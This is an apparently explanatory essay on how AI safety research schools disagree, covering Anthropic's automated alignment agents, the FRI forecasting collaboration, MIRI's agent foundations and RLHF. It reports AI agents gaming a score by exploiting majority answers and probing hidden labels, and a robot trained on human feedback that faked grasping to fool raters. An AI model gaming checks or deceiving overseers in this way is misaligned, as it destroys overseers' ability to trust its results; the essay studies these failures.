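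The comparison with the human researchers is also weaker than it looks. They tuned methods that others had published, whereas the agents could invent new ones and had far more working time. The score of 0.23 is a useful benchmark, but it isn't the limit of what people could do.

### When there is a score to chase

The experiment depended on a score. An agent could submit its predictions and find out at once whether a new method was better, so when one agent made progress, the other eight could see it. Anthropic chose the problem for this reason and warned that most alignment problems are much less neat. Schools of human researchers often disagree about whether a result is progress, and a shared forum would not settle those disagreements.

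Even with a score, the agents found ways to cheat. One found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. Others worked out the hidden answers by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score went up. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. If nine agents with different starting points pursue the same faulty score, they may simply find more ways to exploit it.

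The agents' methods also worked less well on tasks other than the one they were designed for. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, though its code score was still about twice the human score. The second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code.

Anthropic then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that train its products. The method improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, although Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, so the trial does not directly test the method that scored 0.97. The researchers suspect they had not found a good way to draw out the larger model's existing knowledge. One failed trial can't show that the methods are useless at that scale, but there is no evidence yet that the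 variety of ideas led to a better product.

A later experiment suggests that variety is not always necessary. Anthropic had Claude agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents mostly refined methods that were already popular in the research literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used the same published technique. Even so, they closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the behaviour.

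If a known method already works fairly well, improving it may be a better use of time than looking for alternatives. Kuhn expected a shared approach to do best in this situation. But the result doesn't show whether agents with more varied starting points would have found something better, and the agents were again working towards scores that someone else had defined.

### Trying the same thing with people

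Adam Shimi, who had argued against adopting a single paradigm too early, tried to increase variety among human researchers. In 2022 he ran Refine, an incubator at Conjecture for people who wanted to develop new conceptual approaches to alignment. He planned to pay and support participants for about three months while they developed their own research bets, which they could then seek funding to pursue. Like Anthropic's agents, they were supposed to explore different directions while staying in touch.

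Refine was closer to the problem O'Gara describes, because its participants had to decide what to work on as well as how. This also made success much harder to judge. Anthropic could compare two teams on one score after five days, but a new conceptual agenda may take years to produce anything that other researchers can test. Refine also had only a handful of participants and no comparison group. If a participant developed a promising agenda, it would be hard to tell whether the programme had helped or Shimi had picked someone who would have developed it anyway.

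## Do the schools change their minds when they argue with each other?

In Zollman's simulations, researchers who share their results usually end up agreeing, but leading AI safety researchers have argued for years and many of their main disagreements remain. In 2023 Nate Soares of MIRI estimated how long he had spent trying to reach agreement with people whose views were far from MIRI's. He estimated about 100 hours with Paul Christiano, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI. His other estimates were 40 hours with Daniel Dewey, 30 with Nick Beckstead, 20 with Holden Karnofsky and 15 with Tom Davidson, all of Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety. Soares had little confidence in these figures and thought the one for Christiano could be anywhere from 50 to 200.

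He tried ordinary argument, discussions with a facilitator, slow written exchanges and live written debates, and none of them made old disagreements noticeably easier to settle. In 2014 he had half hoped that two people could stay in a room until they agreed. By about 2017 he had concluded that even weeks together would not be enough. He thought established researchers already agreed about most things they could easily test, and that their remaining disagreements came from deep differences in how they saw the world.

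Christiano was the most promising case because he had spent a lot of time working with MIRI's researchers and trying to understand them, and Soares admired his research. Soares reasoned that if 100 hours with Christiano had achieved little, an hour with someone who knew less about MIRI would probably achieve even less. He recognised that Christiano likewise had reason to see him as too entrenched to be worth the time.

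This is one participant's account, with no record of what anyone believed before and after. Soares admits that someone better at explaining his views might have had more success, though he had watched others try to bridge the same gaps without promising results.

He still sees uses for argument. Writing down a view refines it and may persuade readers to join the work. Occasionally arguing with an opponent can expose a weak argument or reveal a plan one had missed, and it can produce small shifts that add up. He gave up only on converting particular opponents who had thought about the question for years. An argument written for such a person probably won't convince them, but it may convince people who are listening. If he is right, the balance between schools changes mainly through newcomers, and public debates, such as the conversations between researchers that MIRI published in 2021, are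 more valuable than their effect on the speakers suggests.

### Agreeing on what would help

The 2022 forum post *Disagreements about Alignment* proposes a less ambitious goal than converting researchers to another school. It distinguishes "rowing", or working hard within one approach, from "steering", or checking which approaches rest on solid foundations. The goal is for researchers to agree on whether an agenda would contribute meaningfully to aligning AGI if it succeeded, not on which agenda is most promising. Two researchers might agree that a reliable lie detector for AI would help, even if one thinks it has a 50% chance of working and the other thinks 5%.

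In most sciences, the post argues, failed predictions settle disagreements like these. Classical mechanics made wrong predictions about the light that hot objects give off, and physicists eventually replaced it with quantum mechanics at small scales. Alignment researchers cannot count on this, because they disagree about how much tests on current models reveal about more capable ones, and more tests of the same kind may not lead them to agree.

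Like Adam Shimi, the author wanted researchers to state their assumptions, but also to let others try to break them. Stuart Armstrong had already cast doubt on the assumption that an AI could learn everything people value by observing them, arguing that humans "can be assigned any values whatsoever". Critics could do most of this work themselves and consult a leading researcher only after finding a serious flaw. The post also proposes an annual conference where people would try to find the exact step at which they start to disagree. The author was unsure whether this would produce anything but frustration, and doubted that many people understood an agenda such as Christiano's well enough to attack it.

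Soares could accept most of this, since none of it requires old opponents to change their minds. But the conditional question still runs into the original problem, because whether an agenda's success would help depends on what advanced AI will be like. Stating assumptions shows people where they disagree, but the available evidence may not be enough to settle the disagreement.

### Eight weeks with the other side

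In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree run a joint study to locate or settle their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023. In an earlier FRI tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster, a generalist with a strong forecasting record, gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other during the tournament. Critics said that participants had not engaged with each other enough and that too few of the experts could make a strong case for concern.

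The second study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), tried to fix both problems. Its 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the risk of extinction below 1%. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and FRI expected them to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. FRI began its search for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the study.

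Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read essays by Karnofsky on why AI might make this the most important century, and most of them attended sessions where they could question specialists in AI risk. Both groups debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view of the larger dispute.

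The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%.

Even this movement may have had little to do with the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six credited the way governments and the public had begun to respond to AI. One person went from 60% to 30% partly for this reason. Another gave a reason closer to the debate, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them. The study had no comparison group that followed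 the news without joining the discussions, so nobody can separate the effect of the news from that of the discussions.

### Did they misunderstand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lasting gap. The participants might have failed to understand one another, expected different things to happen by 2030, had different expectations for the longer term, or held different views of how the world works that went beyond AI.

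Misunderstanding explained little of the disagreement. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists were similar. Both groups knew the sceptics' arguments that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. They also knew the concerned group's arguments, including that alignment is a hard technical problem and that competition may make developers careless.

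The sceptics were much more likely than the concerned participants to say that a strong argument for concern was the need for caution about terrible outcomes, even unlikely ones. Most concerned participants did not think the outcome was that unlikely. Some people on both sides complained that the other side misunderstood them, and Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that people may be able to summarise a view without understanding it deeply.

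### Why shared evidence may not close the gap

Robert Aumann proved that rational people must assign the same probability to a claim if they start from identical priors (their probabilities before seeing any evidence) and have common knowledge of each other's current estimates and rationality. But *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice.

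The effect of different priors can be large. Suppose one person puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and another at 0.1%. Both then see evidence that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Under Bayes' rule, each multiplies their odds by ten:

- The first goes from odds of 1 to 3 to odds of 10 to 3, or about 77%.
- The second goes from odds of 1 to 999 to odds of 10 to 999, or about 1%.

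Both people have reasoned correctly, but the gap between them has grown from about 25 percentage points to 76. To bring the second person up to 25%, the evidence would have to be 333 times as likely if a catastrophe were coming as if one were not.

The participants in FRI's study looked for evidence that would be better at changing their minds. Together with the organisers, they came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 cruxes, and forecast four in more depth. A good crux had to be important and reasonably likely. For example, the median sceptic would have raised their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. But sceptics gave this only about a 0.25% chance, so they expected to learn little from waiting to see whether it happened.

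The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models in the wild could acquire resources, avoid being shut down and plan how to copy themselves. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this crux with two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
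|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

To get a single probability for the finding, Rosenberg and colleagues took the geometric mean of the two people's odds, which gives about 22%. They then weighted the two possible gaps by that probability and its complement. By their calculation the expected gap is 21.5 points, about 5% smaller than before. (The rounded figures in the table give 21.7.)

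The crux is expected to narrow the gap between Blake and Yael only if years pass without evaluators finding the abilities, which would make Yael less worried. If evaluators did find them, Blake's view would hardly change and the gap would widen. Other participants would react differently to such a finding. The median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise tenfold, to 1%, while a few concerned participants would become less worried because the finding would show that the tests were working.

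No single question could have reduced the disagreement by much more than 5%. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it above 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates would then exceed 0.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly argues that if one question could remove most of the disagreement between the groups, they would already disagree less. The institute also did not ask how people would respond if several surprising things happened together.

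### Whom each group would believe

Of the questions due to resolve by 2030, each group would learn most from one about people like themselves. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. The concerned group's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, would halve their estimates of the risk. If three did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change.

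This looks like the deference O'Gara worried about, though Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would take a trusted person's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence. Either way, a school may be easier for its own members to persuade than for its opponents, which fits Soares's experience.

Most of the questions resolve in 2030, when it will be clearer which group made better short-term forecasts. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) surveyed eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters on a different subject, the effects of AI that speeds up AI research, so it cannot show whether the 2023 groups have moved closer together.

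### Where the groups agreed

The groups had more in common when they considered longer periods and a wider range of harms.

| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI outperform people at thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100? | 90% | 88% |
| Will AI cause at least one of several very bad outcomes in the next 1,000 years? | 30% | 40% |
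| Will AI kill more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100? | 1% | 32% |
| When will AI displace humans as the main force shaping the future? | 2450 | 2045 |

The very bad outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. Both groups therefore took the danger seriously but expected it at very different times. Many sceptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The groups still differed widely in the third row, where some people could survive, so the strict definition of existential catastrophe was not the main source of disagreement.

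For some people the definition does matter. A reader of FRI's summary estimated that extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general, and otherwise gave probabilities similar to the concerned group's. Forecasters can also reasonably turn the same ignorance into different numbers. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with one side that certainly has a star and three more that might. The chance of rolling a star is 1/6 if one counts only the known star, and 4/6 if one counts every side that could have one. A choice like this may explain some of the gap between forecasters, but it is unlikely to explain differences of more than a factor of 100.

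### Whether to trust a long argument

The participants also disagreed about things other than AI. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which would make rapid extinction unlikely. Concerned participants started from the fact that large mammals on most continents often died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

They applied these assumptions to the question of what an AI would want. Blake pointed out that nobody tries to hunt down every last cockroach, and saw no reason why an AI should do that to people. Riley, from the concerned group, thought an AI willing to kill most people would probably not care about sparing the rest. The AI might want their resources, see them as a threat, or kill them as a side effect of huge building projects.

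Blake explained why such exchanges get stuck by quoting a researcher who said that most fields can check an argument by observation or mathematics, but that neither is available for AI risk. Concerned participants were more willing to rely on an argument with several theoretical steps. Sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting and wanted to see dangerous behaviour first. More discussion cannot easily settle this, because it mostly adds more of the kind of evidence they disagree about.

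The study is weaker evidence about disputes inside AI safety, since FRI chose the groups for their disagreement and most of the sceptics were generalist forecasters. The concerned participants' estimates ranged from 4% to 65% at the start and from 2.4% to 55% at the end. Those differences are more like those between Soares and Christiano, but the study was not designed to reduce them.

### When rivals can run an experiment

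Adversarial collaborations are more common in psychology and economics, where the two sides can usually collect new data. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such collaborations. About 34% of the scholars reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Tetlock had also worked on the FRI study.

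The 34% is not directly comparable with FRI's results. By a simple count, 15 of FRI's 22 participants changed their forecasts for reasons other than correcting a typing error, but the groups remained far apart. The scholars also tend to favour themselves in their reports. None said the results had supported their opponent's view more than their own, and five complained that their opponent had not moved far enough. Everyone who replied came from a project that had finished or was close to finishing, so people with the worst experiences are probably missing.

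The scholars usually gained a better understanding of when each side was right. As one participant put it, people do not change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". One team discovered that its own choice of analysis had helped cause the conflict with earlier work. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project, but most also thought the results were better. Of the 29 scholars, 27 would do it again, though nine of those only under the right conditions.

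AI safety researchers could do this for claims about current models, such as whether a training method reduces deception or only hides it, but it would be harder for their deeper disagreements. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, part of an adversarial collaboration between theories of consciousness, describes a problem in pre-paradigmatic fields. Each experiment may test one theory directly, while supporters of the others have to add assumptions to get any prediction. They have little confidence in those predictions, so a failed one counts little against their theory. Or the rivals may settle for a test that all their theories can address but that is peripheral to all of them, so the result reaches only what Lakatos called the protective belt.

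### Common ground without conversion

Rival schools can also work together on what they already agree about. Late in 2025, a joint statement from *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* set out points on which the two sides agreed. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and its abilities then surge, while *AI as Normal Technology* expects AI to spread through society more gradually, as earlier technologies did.

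A statement like this can identify policies that make sense whichever side is right, though it cannot show which side that is. One of FRI's sceptics thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, since both were far too high. The two sides can agree most easily on measures with small downsides, such as better testing. Agreement is harder on a long pause in AI development, which has much larger downsides, because the difference between 1% and 25% may decide whether the pause is worthwhile.

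Groups with different expectations can also agree on how to check their forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* was a joint project with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. It analyses a survey in which people forecast AI progress over the year, partly to track whether events were moving towards the surge that *AI 2027* describes. People who take such a survey have to say what they expect before they know the result, without having to accept anyone else's view of AI.

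## What did two rival schools produce after they stopped trying to agree?

In November 2019 Buck Shlegeris, then a researcher at MIRI, answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in a thread that his colleague Rob Bensinger (2019) had announced in *EA Forum AMA*. When asked whether it was a problem that AI safety groups pursued very different agendas and rarely wrote down why, Shlegeris said he found it somewhat concerning. He guessed that the groups had decided they were unlikely to convince each other and had gone their own ways, and he said some also had arguments they were reluctant to share. But he added that fields should sometimes "fracture a bit", and that the groups might develop their own ideas for the next five years and talk more once those ideas were clearer.

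This was a passing remark, and nobody agreed to a timetable. But O'Gara later recommended the same thing, and enough time has passed to see what happened. The two schools Shlegeris had most in mind were MIRI's and the prosaic school, whose best-known theorist was Paul Christiano. Shlegeris partly agreed with MIRI that its leaders might have better things to do than talk to people like Christiano, with whom Soares had already spent many hours.

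### MIRI's search for foundations

MIRI's researchers assumed that people could not make a very capable AI safe by adjusting a system they did not understand. They wanted a theory of goal-directed reasoning first, and from 2013 they worked mainly on agent foundations. Their assumption let them ignore how existing AI systems learned and whether a company could use their results. They could even ignore how long a calculation would take, since they might still learn what good reasoning is from a hopelessly slow procedure.

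Their best-known result is logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published it in 2016. Standard probability theory can't do this, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from their beliefs. Every theorem therefore has a probability of 1, even if finding the proof would take a century. A real reasoner has limited time and has to guess. An AI would face the same difficulty if it had to predict what another program, or a modified version of itself, would do.

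Garrabrant and his colleagues imagined a market where traders can buy a contract on any mathematical claim. The contract pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, and its price on a given day is the claim's probability. A theorem prover keeps adding newly proved claims to a list. The traders are all the strategies that a computer can carry out reasonably quickly. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. Possible gains and losses are those in outcomes that the proofs so far have not ruled out. A logical inductor is any method of setting prices that none of these traders can exploit.

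This condition has many consequences. For example, suppose the prices of a claim and its negation kept adding up to $0.80. A trader could buy both contracts every day and make a certain $0.20, because exactly one of them must pay out. After 1,000 days it would be $200 ahead without any risk. The condition rules this out, so a logical inductor's prices for a claim and its negation must come to add up to $1.

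The market's prices also come to reflect patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a program always produces an even number, but each run is so long that the theorem prover needs years to confirm the result. A trader with a limited budget could bet on "even" every time and reinvest its winnings as the proofs came in. To avoid losing money to this trader forever, the market has to raise the price of "even" towards $1, often long before a result is proved. If no quick strategy can find a pattern, as seems to be the case for the digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near $0.10.

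The paper also gave an algorithm that meets the condition. It simulates a growing list of traders, limits each one's budget, and searches every day for prices at which their combined trades can't make money. The algorithm is far too slow to use. Its guarantees are about the long run, so they don't show how good today's price for a particular claim is. Logical induction answered a hard question about reasoning under uncertainty, but it does not provide a way to give an AI a goal or check which goal it has.

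### What MIRI gave up

In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort from agent foundations to new projects that involved more engineering. It kept most of this work private. Soares said he was most excited about an attempt to find practical foundations for an AI that people could align, without relying on the training methods behind modern machine learning.

By the end of 2020 he thought the project had largely failed. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he wrote that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the subject was too hard, or whether the theory behind it was wrong. Part of the reason for stopping was that progress was too slow for the time he thought was left before AGI. MIRI's leaders remained just as pessimistic about the approaches popular elsewhere.

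This did not settle the value of logical induction or agent foundations, which MIRI continued to study on a smaller scale. In 2020 Garrabrant published a new way to describe the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel worked on how a reasoner can proceed when the truth may not be among its hypotheses.

Isolation may have helped MIRI change course. During the pandemic, many of its researchers lived and worked together in quiet rural places. MIRI reported that they ran more experiments on the questions that divided them and changed direction more often, and that the biggest change was abandoning the 2017 projects. A group can apparently give up its programme without outsiders forcing it to. But MIRI had spent more than three years on that programme, and outsiders could not have pointed out mistakes in work they had never seen.

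The next change was larger. Malo Bourgon (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, explained that in 2023 MIRI had begun to put policy and public communication ahead of research. He had just become its chief executive. He gave two reasons:

- **Less hope for research.** MIRI thought the field had made little progress on the central problem, and it included its own work in that judgement. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were also better than some of its staff had expected. In a poll that autumn, the median MIRI researcher expected AGI in nine years.
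- **More hope for politics.** The public and policymakers had taken the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, was the magazine's most-read page for a week.

MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Gretta Duleba (2024) described this aim as "Shut it down" in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*.

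One staff member dissented in a footnote to Bourgon's post. They agreed that MIRI could help with policy in the short term, but thought it was better at research and should produce technical work that regulators could use, such as ways of measuring whether a system is safe. They also expected to achieve more over the next one to three years by influencing decision-makers at the AI companies than by pursuing regulation.

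MIRI had reversed itself before. Its founders started it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and by about 2003 MIRI was working on alignment instead. In Lakatos's terms, MIRI has replaced parts of its hard core as well as its protective belt. The belief that has lasted since then is that alignment is very hard.

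### From human feedback to ChatGPT

The prosaic school started from a different guess about how people would build AGI. In 2016 Christiano wrote that a large neural network, trained with methods much like existing ones, might reach human-level abilities without any new idea about "how intelligence works". He thought alignment research should focus mainly on that case. Researchers who accepted this could ignore the question of what an ideal reasoner would do and work on the systems they had.

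Many of them were also less worried. *AN #80*, an issue of a newsletter summarising alignment research, described conversations with four relatively optimistic researchers, including Christiano. They doubted that AI would make a sudden leap, and they expected safety to become easier to study as systems improved. They also thought ordinary machine learning researchers would try to fix the problem once there was more evidence of it. Adam Gleave, another of the four, thought there was about a 10% chance that alignment was as hard as a caricature of MIRI's view suggested.

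The school's most widely used result is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It solves a practical problem, which is that people often know what they want when they see it but can't write it down as a scoring rule. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, among them Dario Amodei, tested it on video games and simulated robots. It has three steps:

1. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one.
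2. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score that predicts these choices.
3. The system trains to get high scores from the reward model, while people go on comparing new clips.

The reward model connects scores to choices with a simple formula. If clips A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is:

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that a person picks A is 50%. If A's score is higher by 2, the chance is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match people's choices as closely as possible. Without anyone having to define a backflip, a simulated robot learned to do one from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

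OpenAI later applied the method to language models, with written answers in place of clips. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. That November it released ChatGPT, which used the same approach and gained millions of users, about five years after the prosaic school had tried the idea on toy robots.

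One of the early robots also showed the method's main weakness. It was supposed to pick up an object, but it learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The people rewarding the robot couldn't see enough to tell the difference. A language model can likewise learn to give answers that sound right or flatter the reader.

The problem should get worse as AI improves. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that human feedback works fairly well for current models but probably won't work for superhuman ones, because people can't reliably supervise a system whose work they can't judge. If an AI writes a million lines of code with a hidden flaw that the raters can't find, the training rewards the flaw. The essay says everyone who works on human feedback accepts this limitation. The companies' best guess at a solution is scalable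 oversight. Both schools therefore see the same problem, but they disagree about whether researchers can solve it by gradually improving today's methods.

### Why the records are hard to compare

The prosaic school did better by most ordinary measures. Its main method shaped products that millions of people use, while MIRI produced some admired mathematics and then moved most of its effort elsewhere. But the schools started from unequal positions, so we can't tell much from their results about which had the better ideas or whether separation helped either one.

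The most obvious difference was money. MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million in 2020 and depended on donors, the largest of which was Open Philanthropy. RLHF makes models more useful to customers, so AI companies had a commercial reason to pay for it and would probably have developed something similar even without a safety school. The companies could also offer researchers high salaries and access to the best models. MIRI looked for people with unusual mathematical interests and often sent other applicants to Redwood Research.

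The success of deep learning mattered even more. If AI had advanced through systems built on explicit logic, MIRI's mathematics might have been more useful, and there might have been no models for RLHF to train. The prosaic school deserves credit for correctly guessing how companies would build AI, but nobody has yet been able to test whether its safety methods will still work on systems far more capable than people.

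MIRI's secrecy also makes its failure hard to interpret. Shlegeris worried that secrecy made it harder for very engaged outsiders to contribute. He was not very worried about losing criticism from people who would only have skimmed the work. Since Soares could not tell whether the theory or its execution was at fault, nobody can say whether engaged outsiders would have rescued the project or ended it sooner.

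The schools' leaders stopped trying to convert each other, but ideas and people still moved between the schools. Evan Hubinger's biggest public project at MIRI in 2020 was an overview of 11 leading prosaic proposals for safe AI. MIRI also helped set up an office for Redwood and other groups, and Shlegeris went on to lead Redwood.

### Did they start talking again?

Shlegeris's five years would have ended in November 2024. The schools' main attempt at conversation came within that period, in 2021 and 2022, when MIRI made talking to other researchers a priority and published several of the discussions. The schools then went back to working apart. By 2023 Soares had given up on settling old disagreements through discussion, and in 2024 MIRI was writing mostly for policymakers and the public.

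A dispute in June 2026 shows how far apart they still were. Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett (2026), in *PSA*, warned on LessWrong that almost nobody was working on alignment, by which they meant making sure that superintelligent AI would share human values or follow human instructions. They had met someone who assumed that much of the field did this. Their list of those who did was short:

- the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which was pursuing one of Christiano's ideas
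- probably Sequent, a group that had announced itself the day before
- some scattered people at universities or working independently
- parts of Google DeepMind, which they added later

They classed most other work, including control, policy and tests of what models can do, as indirect. They didn't say this was a mistake, and neither of them worked on alignment.

MIRI was missing from the list, and a reader asked why. Another reader quoted Bensinger, who had said that MIRI still had a very small alignment team but was mainly trying to ensure there was enough time for someone to solve the problem. The first name on the list was the centre associated with Christiano, who had disagreed with MIRI for years. By 2026, the best-known theoretical work on superintelligence was a project that its supporters planned to apply to ordinary language models.

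Christiano still disagreed with the post. He estimated that a few hundred people did direct alignment work, counting research on supervising AI, understanding how training generalises and looking inside models. He accepted that far more people were making small improvements than looking for methods that would work at any level of AI ability. He thought the field was predictably undervaluing the search for such methods, since the small improvements might fail if AI improved very quickly. But he said he had heard the standard arguments for dismissing incremental work many times and found them unpersuasive.

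Much of the dispute was over the meaning of "alignment". One reader separated methods meant to work on an AI of any ability from methods that only need to work on the first superintelligent systems. The second goal may be much easier, and it may be enough if those systems have time to help align their successors. Someone with the first goal will count very few people as alignment researchers, while someone with the second can include much of the prosaic school. Even under a single definition, the authors' list was hard to defend. The same reader pointed out that it included DeepMind's research on debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge, but left out similar work that also produces rewards for training.

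Nguyen and Barnett accepted some of this. They called their original title unnecessarily provocative and changed it to say that almost nobody was "directly" working on aligning superintelligence. They also said they were not confident about where to draw the line. The replies improved the wording, but nobody in the exchange said they had changed their mind about which work would help.

The readers then returned to the older disagreement about theory. One argued that theoretical alignment was in a slump because companies had built very capable AI by trial and error, without first understanding intelligence, so safety research would have to work the same way. Another added that nearly every science since the eighteenth century had begun like this. Others cited general relativity in reply, which Einstein worked out long before anyone could test most of its predictions, and the readers went on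 to argue about nuclear reactors, rockets and stealth aircraft.

The most important reply in *PSA* was that others could learn from the explosion that killed five people in Alfred Nobel's laboratory, but nobody could learn from the first error with a superintelligent AI if it killed everyone. One reader concluded that theory was very hard and would probably fail, but that learning by experiment on superintelligence would be fatal. Another answered that people could delay superintelligence only for a limited time, so experiments on weaker systems were the only realistic plan. The same disagreement separated MIRI from the prosaic school in 2019. The readers could state it clearly but still had no evidence to settle it.

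### The calls to slow down

The schools came closer on policy. In July 2026 laboratory staff supported slowing down in the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. In September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate globally.

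MIRI had wanted something like this for years, though not for as long as people may assume. Bourgon wrote that until shortly before 2023, MIRI had much more hope in a technical solution because an international agreement looked so difficult.

The two sides now agree that companies should not build more capable AI as fast as they can, and that no company or country can solve the problem alone. They disagree about what should happen next. Amodei wants companies to continue at a pace that leaves time for safety work and outside checks. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI hoped for agreements to stop frontier development "for a very long time". Yudkowsky and Soares also want people to enhance their own intelligence before anyone attempts alignment. A slower version of the current approach still ends in disaster if MIRI is right about how hard the problem is, but if the more optimistic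 researchers are closer to right, a long halt would give up large benefits to avoid a danger that researchers could probably have handled.

Both sides mostly cited events as their reasons. Amodei wrote that AI had begun to help build its own successors across the industry. Bourgon cited the abilities of new models and the public's reaction to them. Neither attributed the change to losing an argument with the other school, which fits Soares's experience of debate. But arguments may still have mattered, because they affect which events people find alarming. MIRI had warned for many years about AI that improves itself, and someone who had read those warnings might see automated AI research as a danger where another person would see only higher productivity. The public record doesn't show how much of Amodei's concern came from those warnings.

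Amodei's first proposal could be useful to both sides. MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop a dangerous project if they later decide they must. To use it, governments would need to know what each company was training, and evaluators inside the companies could help them find out.

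## What is lost when two communities study the same subject apart?

Two communities are more likely to repeat each other's work when they study the same subject without talking. MIRI and the prosaic researchers rarely did so because they mostly worked on different problems. Repetition did happen in interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, and some researchers worry that AI safety and AI ethics are losing just as much by working apart.

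### Two communities studying language models

By 2016, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, were already trying to find out what happens inside language models. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), these researchers struggled at first to find an audience, but BlackboxNLP, a workshop started in 2018, immediately became one of the most popular in NLP. In 2020 the field's leading conference gave interpretability its own track.

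The second community began in computer vision. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI started a series of posts about circuits, groups of components inside a network that together do one job. Olah called this work mechanistic interpretability to distinguish it from the usual method in vision research, which highlights the pixels that most affect a network's answer. The new approach was a departure for vision research. But in 2021 some of the group, who had moved to Anthropic, turned to language models. NLP researchers had never relied much on highlighting, and they had already spent five years on questions like Olah's.

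Most of the people who followed Olah into language models did not come from NLP. Many came from outside machine learning because they believed that language models might threaten human survival and that understanding them would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing in academic venues because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI. Many NLP researchers didn't know this work existed, though the people doing it may have thought NLP researchers stayed off the forums for lack of interest.

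Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings of "mechanistic":

- In the strictest sense, the research identifies causes and effects inside a network that explain its output.
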